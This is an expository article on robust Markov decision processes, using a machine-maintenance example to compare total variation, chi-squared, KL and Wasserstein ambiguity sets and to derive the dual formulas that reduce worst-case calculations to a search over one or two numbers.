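# Robust Markov decision processes with divergence-based ambiguity sets

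## Planning with an estimated model, and planning against its errors

A robust Markov decision process is a model for making a sequence of decisions when the planner has only an estimate of the probabilities that govern the outcomes. An ordinary Markov decision process treats those probabilities as exact. The robust version includes a set of plausible alternatives around the estimate, and the planner looks for the plan with the best worst-case performance over that set. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) lists uses in medical decision-making, hospital operations, production planning and energy systems.

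Many planners define the ambiguity set with a divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This is practical because, for the common divergences, they can find the least favourable distribution in the set by searching over only one or two numbers. A robust plan therefore takes little more computing than an ordinary one.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process describes a system that is in one of several states at any time. In each period, the planner sees the current state and picks an action. The planner receives a reward, which may be negative, and the system moves at random to its next state. Each pair of state and action has a row of transition probabilities, one for each possible next state, that add up to one. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.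 Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, dates the model to the late 1940s and the 1950s, when operations researchers used it mainly to manage inventories.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Planners usually compare policies by their expected discounted reward, which multiplies a reward received t periods from now by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 in every period has a total discounted value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future periods that matter. One can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the process stops at the end of any period.

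The value function v assigns to each state the expected discounted reward from starting there. Under the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

v(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ q(s′) v(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, q is the row of transition probabilities for state s and action a, and the sum runs over next states s′. The best value of a state is the best available combination of immediate reward and future value. A problem with 64 states and two actions has 2⁶⁴ policies that fix one action per state, far too many to compare one by one, but its Bellman equation has only 64 unknowns. Once the equation is solved, taking an action that attains the maximum in each state gives an optimal policy. This policy is deterministic, depends only on the current state, and is optimal from every starting state.

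Value iteration is the simplest way to solve the equation. The planner starts with any guess for v, puts it into the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess and repeats. Neither averaging over next states nor taking a maximum can increase the largest error in the guess, so the multiplication by γ reduces that error to at most γ times its previous size in every sweep.

### A machine that can fail

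The running example is a small maintenance problem. Similar problems arise in practice, and *A data-driven robust approach to a problem of optimal replacement in maintenance* (Shahri Majarshin, 2025) applies robust Markov decision processes to the replacement of equipment that wears out at random. The machine in the example has two states, working and failed, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | Chance of working next period | Chance of having failed |
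|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Run | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Working | Maintain | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Failed | Repair | −20 | 1 | 0 |

The 0.1 in the first line is an estimate. For now the planner takes it at face value.

Value iteration from a guess of zero gives 10 for the working state and −20 for the failed state after one sweep, then 16.3 and −11, then 22.2 and −5.3. After 85 sweeps the values are within 0.01 of the answer. With only two states, algebra is quicker. If the planner always runs the machine, the two values satisfy

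v(failed) = −20 + 0.9 v(working)

v(working) = 10 + 0.9 [ 0.9 v(working) + 0.1 v(failed) ]

Substituting the first line into the second gives v(working) = 8.2 + 0.891 v(working), so v(working) = 8.2/0.109, about 75.2, and v(failed) is about 47.7. Always maintaining earns 5 in every period, for a total value of 5/0.1 = 50, so running is much better. Running also satisfies the Bellman optimality condition, since maintaining for one period and running from then on gives 5 + 0.9 × 75.2 = 72.7, slightly less than 75.2.

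### When the estimate is wrong

Suppose the machine really fails with probability 0.25. The same algebra then gives v(working) = 5.5/0.1225, about 44.9. The plan that promised 75.2 delivers 44.9, and the planner would have done better to maintain the machine and collect 50. For a general failure probability x, running is worth

(10 − 18x) / (0.1 + 0.09x)

and this drops below 50 once x passes 2/9, about 0.22.

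An error of 0.15 in one probability lowers the value by 30 units because the loss recurs in every period that starts with a working machine. Under the estimated model, a working machine is worth 27.5 more than a failed one, so an extra 0.15 chance of failure loses 0.9 × 0.15 × 27.5, or about 3.7, in each such period. Under the true probabilities, the discounted number of these periods is about 8.2, which gives a total loss of 30.3. A discount factor closer to 1 increases the discounted number of periods and therefore the total loss.

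Errors of this size can arise by chance in a small sample. Suppose the estimate of 0.1 came from two failures in twenty runs. A machine with a true failure probability of 0.25 shows two failures or fewer in twenty runs about 9% of the time. Optimising makes the problem worse, because the planner picks whichever action looks best. Take a machine whose true failure probability is exactly 2/9, so that running and maintaining are both worth 50. The planner estimates the value of running from the sample and reports the larger of that estimate and 50. The reported value is never too low, and it is too high whenever failures make up less than 2/9 of the sample.

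Mastin and Jaillet, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, study the general case in which a planner computes a policy from estimated transition probabilities but the system follows different ones. Given a limit on the distance between the two sets of probabilities, they derive upper bounds on the reward the planner loses. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, describe estimation error as a limiting factor in applying Markov decision processes. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, wrote that planners at the time usually ignored these errors and optimised as though the estimates were correct.

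### Bad luck and a bad model

Two different things can make a machine earn less than its computed value, and robust planning addresses only one of them.

Even if the estimated failure probability of 0.1 is exactly right, the discounted total from a single machine varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 16.4 around the mean of 75.2. This variation averages out over many independent machines, and for an owner with a thousand of them, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.5. But if machines of this type actually fail with probability 0.25, the fleet's average will be near 44.9, and buying more machines won't raise it.

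Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, call the first effect internal variance and the second parametric variance. They measured parametric variance using data from a mail-order clothing firm that decided every two or three weeks which customers to send a catalogue. They sorted customers into 64 states by how recently and how often each had bought and how much each had spent. They then split 164 million observations at random into 250 equal parts, estimated a separate model from each part and computed the value of the firm's existing mailing policy under each model.

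Estimated from the full data, that value was $28.54, averaged over the states. The estimates from the 250 parts ranged from $24 to $31, even though the firm and the policy were the same every time. Each part held about 657,000 observations, or about 1,400 per possible transition, and few planners have that much data. Mannor and colleagues attribute the spread to the value function, which is linear in the rewards but depends on the transition probabilities through a matrix inverse. Errors in the probabilities therefore bias the estimated value as well as adding variance, most strongly when the discount factor is close to 1.

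Iyengar follows decision analysts in using "uncertainty" for random outcomes with known probabilities and "ambiguity" for probabilities that are themselves unknown. In these terms, Ho and colleagues describe the planner in a robust Markov decision process as "risk neutral but ambiguity averse", meaning that it judges a policy by its average outcome under the worst-case model. Someone who owns one machine and fears a single early breakdown needs an objective that penalises risk directly.

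### The worst case over a set of models

The robust formulation starts from the nominal model, or nominal kernel, which is the set of transition probabilities estimated from data or built into a simulator. The planner then defines an ambiguity set around it, which many papers call an "uncertainty set", containing every kernel the plan should withstand. The size of this set may come from statistical confidence intervals or expert knowledge of the system (*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, 2025). If a divergence determines the set's shape, a single number, the radius ρ, controls how large it is.

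The planner then solves a max-min problem:

max over policies π, min over models P in the ambiguity set, of the expected discounted reward of π under P

The inner minimum is the robust value of the policy π. The outer maximum picks the policy whose robust value is highest.

Researchers often describe the problem as a game in which the planner announces a policy and an opponent, called nature, responds with the model in the set that is worst for that policy. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings et al., 2024) shows that the problem can be formulated exactly as a two-player stochastic game in which the planner maximises a payoff and nature minimises it. Nature's response gives a lower bound on the policy's performance across the set. Computing this bound is manageable only when nature can choose its worst case independently in each state, a condition called rectangularity.

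The floor comes with a guarantee whose proof takes one line. A minimum over a set is no larger than the value at any single member of the set. So if the true model belongs to the ambiguity set, then

robust value of π ≤ true expected discounted reward of π

This lower bound holds for every policy, including one chosen without any optimisation, so it is useful for evaluating plans as well as making them. The max-min policy has the highest lower bound.

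In the machine example, the robust value is a guaranteed floor only if the true failure probability lies in the ambiguity set. Suppose the planner admits any failure probability between 0.05 and 0.15. Running earns less as failures become more likely, so its robust value is its value at 0.15, about 64.3. If the true probability is 0.12, running earns about 70.8, which is above the floor. If it is 0.25, which is outside the set, running earns only 44.9. Any set that extends past 2/9 makes maintenance the robust choice, with a value of 50, but if the estimate was right, running would have earned 75.2.

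Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives an upper bound, which Iyengar calls the optimistic value. For running, under the same set from 0.05 to 0.15, this bound is about 87.1. If the set contains the true probability, the true value lies between 64.3 and 87.1, and the width of that range indicates how much the planner knows.

The worst-case guarantee depends on the ambiguity set containing the true parameters, which data can rarely establish with certainty. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use a record of past transitions to build a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with probability 1 − β, for a β that the planner sets in advance. They then choose the policy with the best worst case over that region. With confidence of at least 1 − β, the policy's expected return is at least its computed worst case. Even when this bound holds, an individual machine can fall short of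 it by failing early.

### From uncertain matrices to sample counts

Silver (1963) studied this problem soon after Markov decision processes were introduced, in the MIT technical report *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, formulated it as a game. They adapted policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, to both the max-min and the max-max problem. They also considered a Bayesian planner, who puts a probability distribution over the possible models, and used the max-min and max-max solutions to bound that planner's expected return.

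These ideas required heavy computation for a long time. Satia and Lave, like several who followed them, confined the transition probabilities to a polytope, a region with flat faces. Iyengar objected that this work gave no method for constructing the polytope and that solving the robust problem took at least an order of magnitude more computation than solving the ordinary one. Nilim and El Ghaoui argued that polytopes, especially separate intervals for each probability, may describe estimation error poorly and lead to very cautious policies.

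The main advance came from two parallel lines of work that began in 2002 and reached journals in 2005. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui defined their ambiguity sets with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions that is closely tied to statistical likelihood. They reduced each worst-case calculation to a search over a single number, so robust planning takes more computation than ordinary planning by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. Iyengar independently found similar computational results and credited Nilim and El Ghaoui with having them first. He focused on the theory, borrowing the rectangularity condition from economists who study choice under ambiguity and proving that under it the Bellman equation and its main consequences carry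 over to the worst case.

Computer scientists who verify software and hardware arrived at related models by starting from Markov chains whose probabilities are known only to lie within an interval. Suilen and colleagues consider these researchers' software more mature than anything in artificial intelligence or operations research, although the newer algorithms mostly come from those two fields.

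After Wiesemann and colleagues tied the ambiguity set to an observation history in 2013, a good part of the research turned to how many samples a planner needs to find a nearly optimal robust policy, a question from statistical learning theory. In the earlier work, the set mostly covers estimation error. In the learning work, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it up, the samples come from the nominal model, and the set is fixed beforehand to represent the ways the world may differ from that model. The planner must therefore handle both the sampling error in its estimate of the nominal model and the possible difference between that model and the world.

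Whether robustness makes learning harder depends on the divergence. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that with small sets based on total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions), the robust problem needs as many samples as the ordinary one. With chi-squared sets, which measure squared differences relative to the nominal probabilities, it sometimes needs more. Work continues on Kullback-Leibler sets, for which Wang's *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) lowers the best known upper bound on the number of samples. It also proves a lower bound for sets of any size, whereas earlier lower bounds covered only some sizes.

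## Choosing how to measure the error in each row

The machine's ambiguity set was an interval because a row with two possible next states has only one free number. A row with more next states can be wrong in many directions, so the planner needs a rule for how far the true row may be from the nominal row q. The usual rule is to pick a divergence D and a radius ρ, and admit every distribution p with D(p, q) ≤ ρ. The choice of D determines which errors the plan guards against. Divergences differ most in how they treat next states with zero nominal probability, and that difference can matter more than the radius.

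### Three divergences

Most of the divergences in use are f-divergences, which compare two distributions through the ratios p(s′)/q(s′):

D(p, q) = Σ q(s′) f( p(s′)/q(s′) )

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when p equals q and is never negative. Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, analyse robust planning with the three divergences in the table. The table's last column compares the nominal row q = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) with p = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4).

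| Divergence | f(t) | Written out | Value for this p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | half the absolute value of t − 1 | half the sum of the absolute differences | 0.2 |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | Σ (p − q)²/q | 0.2 |
| KL (Kullback-Leibler) | t log t | Σ p log(p/q) | 0.092 |

If the three next states are worth v = (0, 5, 10), the expected next value is 7.5 under q and 6 under p.

Nilim and El Ghaoui used KL, while Iyengar used the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation, according to *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021).

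Total variation depends only on how much probability moves, while chi-squared and KL divergence also depend on the nominal probabilities of the states involved. If 0.05 of probability moves between the two next states in a row, the total variation is 0.05 whatever their nominal probabilities. If both states had nominal probability 0.5, the chi-squared divergence is 0.01 and the KL divergence is 0.005. If the receiving state had nominal probability 0.001, its probability is now 51 times the nominal value, and the chi-squared and KL divergences are 2.5 and 0.15. Chi-squared and KL balls therefore allow smaller absolute changes to the probabilities of rare events than to those of common ones.

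### Which ball contains which

Two inequalities put the balls in order. Since log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t,

Σ p log(p/q) ≤ Σ p (p/q − 1) = Σ (p − q)²/q

so the KL divergence is at most the chi-squared divergence. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, bounds total variation by KL:

total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

A chi-squared ball of radius ρ therefore lies inside the KL ball of radius ρ, which lies inside the total variation ball of radius √(ρ/2). Comparing chi-squared with total variation directly gives a tighter bound, a total variation ball of radius ½√ρ. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) show in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the chi-squared divergence is the largest value, over all functions of the next state, of the squared change in the function's mean divided by its nominal variance. A function that equals 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise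 has variance at most 1/4, so the probability of any event can change by at most ½√ρ.

A larger ball has a lower worst case, and a lower bound computed for it also holds for every ball inside it. With q and v as above and ρ = 0.2, the worst expected next value is 6.0 over the chi-squared ball and 5.2 over the KL ball. It is 4.3 over the total variation ball of radius √0.1, about 0.32, if these three next states are the only ones possible.

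No containment of this kind holds in the other direction. However small the total variation ball, it can contain distributions with a very large chi-squared divergence, because the divergence grows quickly when even a little probability moves to a sufficiently rare state.

Equal radii therefore mean different things under different divergences, as Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*. For small changes, the KL divergence is roughly half the chi-squared divergence, so a KL radius of 0.1 is a closer match to a chi-squared radius of 0.2. In the example, this KL radius gives a worst case of 5.9, close to the chi-squared figure of 6.0.

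### Next states the nominal model rules out

Now add a fourth next state, a disaster worth −100 that the nominal model gives probability zero.

A total variation ball of radius 0.2, defined by absolute differences, lets nature move up to 0.2 of probability from any state to any other. The most damaging move is from the state worth 10 to the disaster, which lowers the expected value by 0.2 × 110 = 22, from 7.5 to −14.5. The chi-squared and KL worst cases at radius 0.2 are still 6.0 and 5.2, however bad the disaster is.

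Whether a ball can include distributions that put probability on a state the nominal model excludes depends on how fast f grows. When the nominal probability q(s′) is zero, the ratio p(s′)/q(s′) is undefined. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) sets out the usual convention, which replaces the missing term with p(s′) times the limit of f(t)/t as t grows. For total variation this limit is ½, so putting probability on such a state adds a finite amount to the divergence. For chi-squared and KL the limit is infinite, so any distribution that gives the state positive probability lies outside every ball of finite radius. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) reports the term "pop" for giving positive probability to a scenario the nominal model excludes, which total variation can do and KL cannot.

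Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, see an advantage in chi-squared and KL sets when the learner can collect data only by acting in the nominal environment. With a total variation set, the learner may need to know about states it rarely or never visits. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, prove that this can make learning impossible. In their example, the learner starts in a good state that the nominal model never leaves, while the worst-case model moves it to a bad state with probability ρ. However long the learner trains, it never finds out which action is best in the bad state. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) also needs an extra assumption for total variation sets that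 chi-squared and KL sets satisfy automatically.

That argument concerns what a learner can find out, and it doesn't show that the unseen state is harmless. Whether a planner should disregard the state depends on why its estimated probability is zero. Some zeros reflect how the system works; for example, stock in a warehouse can't rise without a delivery. Others only mean that an event didn't occur in the sample. A next state with true probability 0.001 fails to appear in 100 observations about 90% of the time. When that happens, no chi-squared or KL ball around the estimated row contains the true row, however large its radius, so the robust value is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true value.

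A planner who doubts that the disaster state's probability is really zero can give it some probability before drawing the ball. Suppose the planner gives it a nominal probability of 0.01, taken proportionally from the other three states. Nature can then raise that probability to about 0.052 within a chi-squared ball of radius 0.2, and the worst-case value falls from 6.0 to 1.4. The planner has to choose the 0.01, and the answer depends heavily on it.

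### Total variation with and without the restriction

Many papers that use total variation also forbid probability on states whose nominal probability is zero. Kuhn and colleagues call this the restricted set and report that most of the literature on total variation uses it. Lu and colleagues observe that earlier sample-size results for robust Markov decision processes with total variation relied on a duality theorem for f-divergences that implicitly requires the restriction. They count the paper by Xu and colleagues among these, although its written definition is half the sum of absolute differences and allows all distributions on the state space. A reader therefore has to check the proofs or the dual formula to know whether a paper uses the restriction. Lu and colleagues prove a similar dual formula without it, which contains the lowest value over all states, including those with nominal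 probability zero.

With the restriction, the worst case over the total variation ball of radius 0.2 is 5.5 in the example, because the most damaging change now moves a probability of 0.2 from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0.

This can change the plan as well as its value. In the machine example's nominal model, a maintained machine never fails and a repair always works. Chi-squared, KL and restricted total variation balls all leave those two rows fixed, so only the failure probability of a running machine can rise. Maintenance becomes the robust choice when the ball is large enough to include a failure probability of 2/9. This requires a radius of about 0.17 for chi-squared, 0.064 for KL or 0.12 for total variation.

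Suppose instead the planner puts an unrestricted total variation ball of the same radius around all three rows. This set allows for unseen failures, so nature can now make maintained machines fail and repairs go wrong too. At a radius of 0.05, always maintaining is worth about 38.8 instead of 50, and always running is worth about 62.8. Running remains the better choice at every radius, since nature can raise the failure probability of a maintained machine by at least as much as that of a running one. Under the other sets, the planner abandons running.

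### When the ball admits the worst state for certain

A radius is too large to be informative if it lets nature pick the worst next state with certainty. For a state with nominal probability x, that happens at a radius of

- 1/x − 1 for chi-squared
- log(1/x) for KL
- 1 − x for total variation

In the example, the worst seen state has value 0 and nominal probability 0.1, so the thresholds are 9 for chi-squared, log 10 ≈ 2.30 for KL and 0.9 for total variation. At these radii, the chi-squared and KL balls already contain every distribution over the three seen states, so raising the radius further has no effect. An unrestricted total variation ball of radius 0.9 gives a worst-case expected value of −90, because nature can move probability 0.9 to the disaster.

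If the worst state has nominal probability 0.001, the smallest radius that lets all probability move to that state is 999 for chi-squared, 6.9 for KL and 0.999 for total variation. Raising a total variation radius above 1 has no effect, but a chi-squared radius of 5 may be moderate or extreme depending on the row.

Wang applies the KL threshold to a whole model. Let x be the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel. Once the radius reaches log(1/x), robust planning reduces to planning for the worst path that the nominal model allows, and the sizes of the positive probabilities no longer matter.

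### Factors of two and reversed arguments

Papers use the same names for slightly different quantities, so a radius copied from one to another may not mean what the planner expects.

Xu and colleagues define total variation with a factor of ½, while Ghosh and colleagues use f(t) = |t − 1|, without that factor. A radius of 0.2 without the factor is therefore equivalent to a radius of 0.1 in the table above, which includes it. In the disaster example, using 0.2 instead of 0.1 in the table's convention changes the result from −3.5 to −14.5.

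Papers also scale the chi-squared divergence differently. Chen, Wang and Si (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the k = 2 case of f(t) = (tᵏ − kt + k − 1)/(k(k − 1)), which is (t − 1)²/2, half the function used here. A ball of radius 0.2 in their convention has radius 0.4 in this one, and its worst case for the three seen states is 5.4 instead of 6.0. Huang and colleagues state that their version has no factor ½.

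For KL, the order of the arguments matters more than any constant. The KL ball above bounds Σ p log(p/q), an average under the candidate distribution p, but some papers instead bound Σ q log(q/p), an average under the nominal distribution q. Kuhn and colleagues call the set defined by this second bound a likelihood ambiguity set, because when q is the observed frequencies, the set contains the distributions that make the data sufficiently likely. They cite Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) as an example from robust Markov decision processes.

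Reversing the arguments of the KL divergence lets nature put probability on the disaster again. Moving a share m of probability to an unseen state, proportionally from all the others, gives a divergence of log(1/(1 − m)), which is finite. At radius 0.2 nature can move about 0.18, so the worst case is −12 or lower. This agrees with the likelihood interpretation, since a finite sample can contain no disasters even when they have a small probability. Swapping p and q in the chi-squared formula has a similar effect. Kuhn and colleagues call the version used here Pearson and the swapped one Neyman. Some papers write p for the nominal distribution, so the letters alone don't show which version a paper uses.

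### Wasserstein and Lp balls

The f-divergences don't account for how similar two states are. If the states are water levels in a reservoir, confusing 50% with 51% counts as much as confusing 50% with 5%, given the same probabilities. The Wasserstein distance includes how far apart the states are. If you picture the two distributions as piles of sand, it is the least total work, mass times distance, needed to turn one pile into the other.

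Suppose the four next states lie on a line, one step apart, in the order disaster, 0, 5, 10. With a Wasserstein radius of 0.2, nature can use half the radius to move all 0.1 of the probability at the state worth 0 one step to the disaster. It uses the other half to move 0.05 of probability two steps to the disaster from the state worth 5. The worst case is 7.5 − 10 − 5.25 = −7.75. If the disaster is ten steps from the nearest seen state instead of one, the worst case is 5.5. An unseen state therefore affects the plan more when it is closer to the seen ones. However, the planner must supply a meaningful distance between states, which categories such as "working" and "failed" may not have, and the inner problem requires a search over possible destinations for each next state. The convention needs checking here as well, because Xu and colleagues raise the distance to a power without taking the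 root afterwards, so their radius is in that power of the distance unit.

An Lp ball bounds the Lp norm of p − q. An L1 ball of radius 2r is the same as a total variation ball of radius r, and an L2 ball limits the Euclidean distance between p and q. In the disaster example, an L2 ball of radius 0.2 gives a worst case of −10.7. Like total variation, these norms measure absolute changes in probability and let probability reach unseen states unless the planner forbids it.

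### What speaks for each choice

Total variation is the simplest to interpret, because its radius is the most that the probability of any event can change. Kuhn and colleagues connect it to a model of contaminated data. If a fraction r of the records come from some arbitrary other source, the clean and contaminated distributions differ by at most r in total variation, so a planner who believes that up to 5% of the records are miscoded has a reason to choose a radius of 0.05. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, find that learning a robust plan takes fewer samples than learning an ordinary one once the total variation radius is well above 1 − γ. The drawback is that nature moves all the probability it can to the single worst state, so one implausible state with a terrible value can dominate the plan in every row from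 which the system could supposedly reach it.

Chi-squared suits a planner who trusts the list of possible next states but not their probabilities. At small radii, the worst case is the nominal mean minus √(ρ × nominal variance), so actions with more variable outcomes get a larger penalty. In the example, the mean is 7.5 and the variance is 11.25, so the worst case is 7.5 − √(0.2 × 11.25) = 6.0. The formula fails at larger radii, where it would require negative probabilities. Learning a plan with chi-squared sets can also take more samples.

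KL makes the same assumption about unseen states. Below the certainty threshold, its worst-case distribution multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that falls exponentially with the state's value, so every seen state keeps a positive probability. Rare states still make learning difficult, as Wang's bounds on the number of samples depend on the smallest positive probability in the nominal model.

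## Reducing the worst case to a search over one or two numbers

Every worst-case value in the disaster example is a minimum over all the distributions in a ball. With three next states, a planner can find this minimum almost by hand. With 1,000 next states, there are 1,000 unknown probabilities, and value iteration has to find a new minimum for every state and action in every sweep. Convex duality reduces each minimization to a search over one or two numbers, regardless of how many next states there are.

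The method replaces the constraints that define the ball with penalties for violating them. Each penalty has a weight called a dual variable, one for each constraint. With the right weights, the unconstrained minimum of the penalized objective equals the worst-case value inside the ball.

### From a ball to two prices

For one state and action, nature's problem is to minimise the mean next-state value

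Σ p(s′) v(s′)

over all p that satisfy Σ q(s′) f( p(s′)/q(s′) ) ≤ ρ, add up to one and have no negative entries. Suppose for now that every next state has a positive nominal probability.

The first step is to replace the unknown probabilities p(s′) with the ratios L(s′) = p(s′)/q(s′). In the example with q = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the distribution p = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) has ratios 2, 4/3 and 2/3. E_q denotes the average weighted by the nominal probabilities q. Since p = qL, the mean under p is E_q[L v], the radius constraint is E_q[f(L)] ≤ ρ, and the requirement that p adds up to one is E_q[L] = 1. Every quantity is now an average under q.

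Next, attach a price λ ≥ 0 to the radius constraint and a price η to the sum. Together with the objective they form the Lagrangian:

E_q[L v] + λ ( E_q[f(L)] − ρ ) − η ( E_q[L] − 1 )

Nature pays λ for each unit of divergence above the radius and gets λ back for each unit below it. The price η can have either sign, because the sum can miss one in either direction. Collecting the terms that contain L gives

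η − λρ + E_q[ L (v − η) + λ f(L) ]

Without the constraints, the ratio in one state no longer restricts the ratio in another, so nature can minimise each state's term separately. A problem with 1,000 unknowns splits into 1,000 single-variable problems of the same form, where nature chooses t ≥ 0 to minimise t(v − η) + λ f(t).

The solution uses the conjugate of f, defined as

f*(s) = max over t ≥ 0 of [ s t − f(t) ]

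This is the greatest height by which a straight line of slope s through the origin rises above the graph of f. (Where the height has no limit, f* is infinite.) For λ > 0, dividing the one-state problem by λ and changing its sign turns it into this maximum with s = (η − v)/λ, so its minimum is −λ f*((η − v)/λ). Putting that back gives the dual function:

η − λρ − λ E_q[ f*( (η − v)/λ ) ]

The planner maximises the dual objective over λ ≥ 0 and η. At λ = 0, the last term is defined as its limit as λ falls to zero. For KL and chi-squared, the maximum over η at λ = 0 is the lowest next-state value in the row.

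*Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Si, 2025) derives a more general version in which all the actions in a state share one radius. It has one λ for the state and one η for each action, and with a single action it reduces to the formula above. The paper also lets rewards depend on the next state, as sales do in an inventory problem where demand can be worked out from the next stock level. The same formula covers that case if v(s′) stands for the reward on reaching s′ plus γ times the value of s′.

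Papers on statistics and machine learning usually maximise an expected loss instead, so their formula is the infimum of η + λρ + λ E_q[f*((loss − η)/λ)]. Setting the loss to −v, replacing η by −η and changing the overall sign gives the version for rewards.

### Any prices give a safe lower bound

Take any distribution p in the ball and any λ ≥ 0 and η. Its divergence is at most ρ, so the λ term in the Lagrangian is zero or negative. Its probabilities add up to one, so the η term is zero. The Lagrangian at p is therefore no larger than the mean of v under p. The dual function is the minimum of the Lagrangian over all nonnegative ratios, including those of p, so it is no larger either. Hence

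dual function at (λ, η) ≤ mean of v under p, for every p in the ball

Because of this inequality, called weak duality, stopping the search over λ early or rounding λ badly gives a value that is too low but still a valid lower bound on the worst-case mean. Stopping a direct search over the distributions early gives a mean that is too high, so the true mean may fall below it. The lower bound from the search over λ also holds for the whole plan, because lowering the inner value in any row can only lower the robust values that value iteration computes.

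### Why the best bound is exact

Whenever the radius is positive, convexity ensures that the best lower bound equals the true worst case. Weak duality alone would allow the bound to fall short, leaving a duality gap.

Let W(r) be the worst-case mean at radius r. A larger ball contains every smaller one, so W never rises with r. W is also convex. Because f is convex, an equal mixture of the worst-case distributions at two radii has divergence at most the average of the radii. The mixture's mean is the average of the two worst-case means, so the worst-case mean at the average radius is no higher than this average.

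A convex curve lies on or above any of its tangent lines. Choose λ so that the tangent at ρ has slope −λ (at a corner, any line that touches the curve from below will do). Then for every radius r,

W(r) ≥ W(ρ) − λ (r − ρ)

Let p be any distribution, inside the ball or not, and let r be its divergence. The mean under p is at least W(r), so the mean plus λ(r − ρ) is at least W(ρ). Nature therefore can't get below W(ρ) even when this penalty term replaces the radius constraint.

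The sum constraint works the same way. With λ fixed, the minimum of E_q[L v + λ f(L)] over p whose entries sum to m instead of one is also a convex function of m, and the slope of its tangent at m = 1 is the required η. The best dual value is therefore at least W(ρ). By weak duality it is also at most W(ρ), so the two are equal.

The argument needs the curve W to extend on both sides of the point where the line touches it. It does when the radius is positive, because q and small rescalings of q that add up to slightly more or less than one then lie strictly inside the ball. At ρ = 0 the ball contains only q, and for KL and chi-squared W starts with a vertical drop, so no finite λ matches its slope. Kuhn and colleagues prove the result in this form in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, for both finite rows and infinitely many outcomes. Weak duality needs only that the nominal mean is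 not infinitely bad, and equality follows if the radius is also positive and f is continuous at 1.

The tangent also shows that λ is the rate at which the worst case falls as the radius grows. A planner who has solved the dual therefore knows how sensitive the answer is to the radius, which is usually uncertain.

### The KL ball

For KL, f(t) = t log t. The slope of s t − t log t is s − log t − 1, which is zero at t = exp(s − 1), and the maximum there is exp(s − 1) as well. So f*(s) = exp(s − 1), and the dual function is

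η − λρ − λ E_q[ exp( (η − v)/λ − 1 ) ]

The best η for a given λ makes the average of the exponentials equal to one, which means η = λ − λ log E_q[exp(−v/λ)]. Substituting it leaves one number to search over:

worst case = max over λ ≥ 0 of −λ log E_q[ exp(−v/λ) ] − λρ

The minimisation for each state also gives the worst distribution. The best ratio is L = exp((η − v)/λ − 1), and with the best η this becomes

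p(s′) = q(s′) exp(−v(s′)/λ) / E_q[ exp(−v/λ) ]

This operation is called exponential tilting, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. A small λ tilts the row heavily towards bad states, while a large λ barely changes it.

The table applies this to q = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), v = (0, 5, 10) and ρ = 0.1, for which the nominal mean is 7.5.

| λ | Dual function | KL divergence of the tilted row | Mean under the tilted row |
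|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.90 | 1.415 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 5.66 | 0.297 | 4.68 |
| 8.34 | 5.91 | 0.100 | 5.91 |
| 10 | 5.88 | 0.068 | 6.20 |
| 20 | 5.20 | 0.016 | 6.89 |

The best λ is about 8.3 and the worst case is about 5.91. The tilted row is about (0.224, 0.370, 0.406), so the chance of the worst state has more than doubled and the chance of the best state has fallen by a third. Each increase of 5 in value multiplies p/q by 0.55.

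The third column shows how to search for the best λ. The slope of the dual function at λ is the divergence of the tilted row minus ρ. If the tilted row lies outside the ball, λ is too small, and if it lies strictly inside, λ is too large, so the planner can repeatedly halve an interval. The best λ is never above the range of v divided by ρ, which is 100 here, because beyond that the term λρ exceeds the whole range and λ = 0 does at least as well. Iyengar gives the same bounds on λ. Halving the interval from 0 to 100 fourteen times reduces its width to 0.006, and each halving takes one pass over the row.

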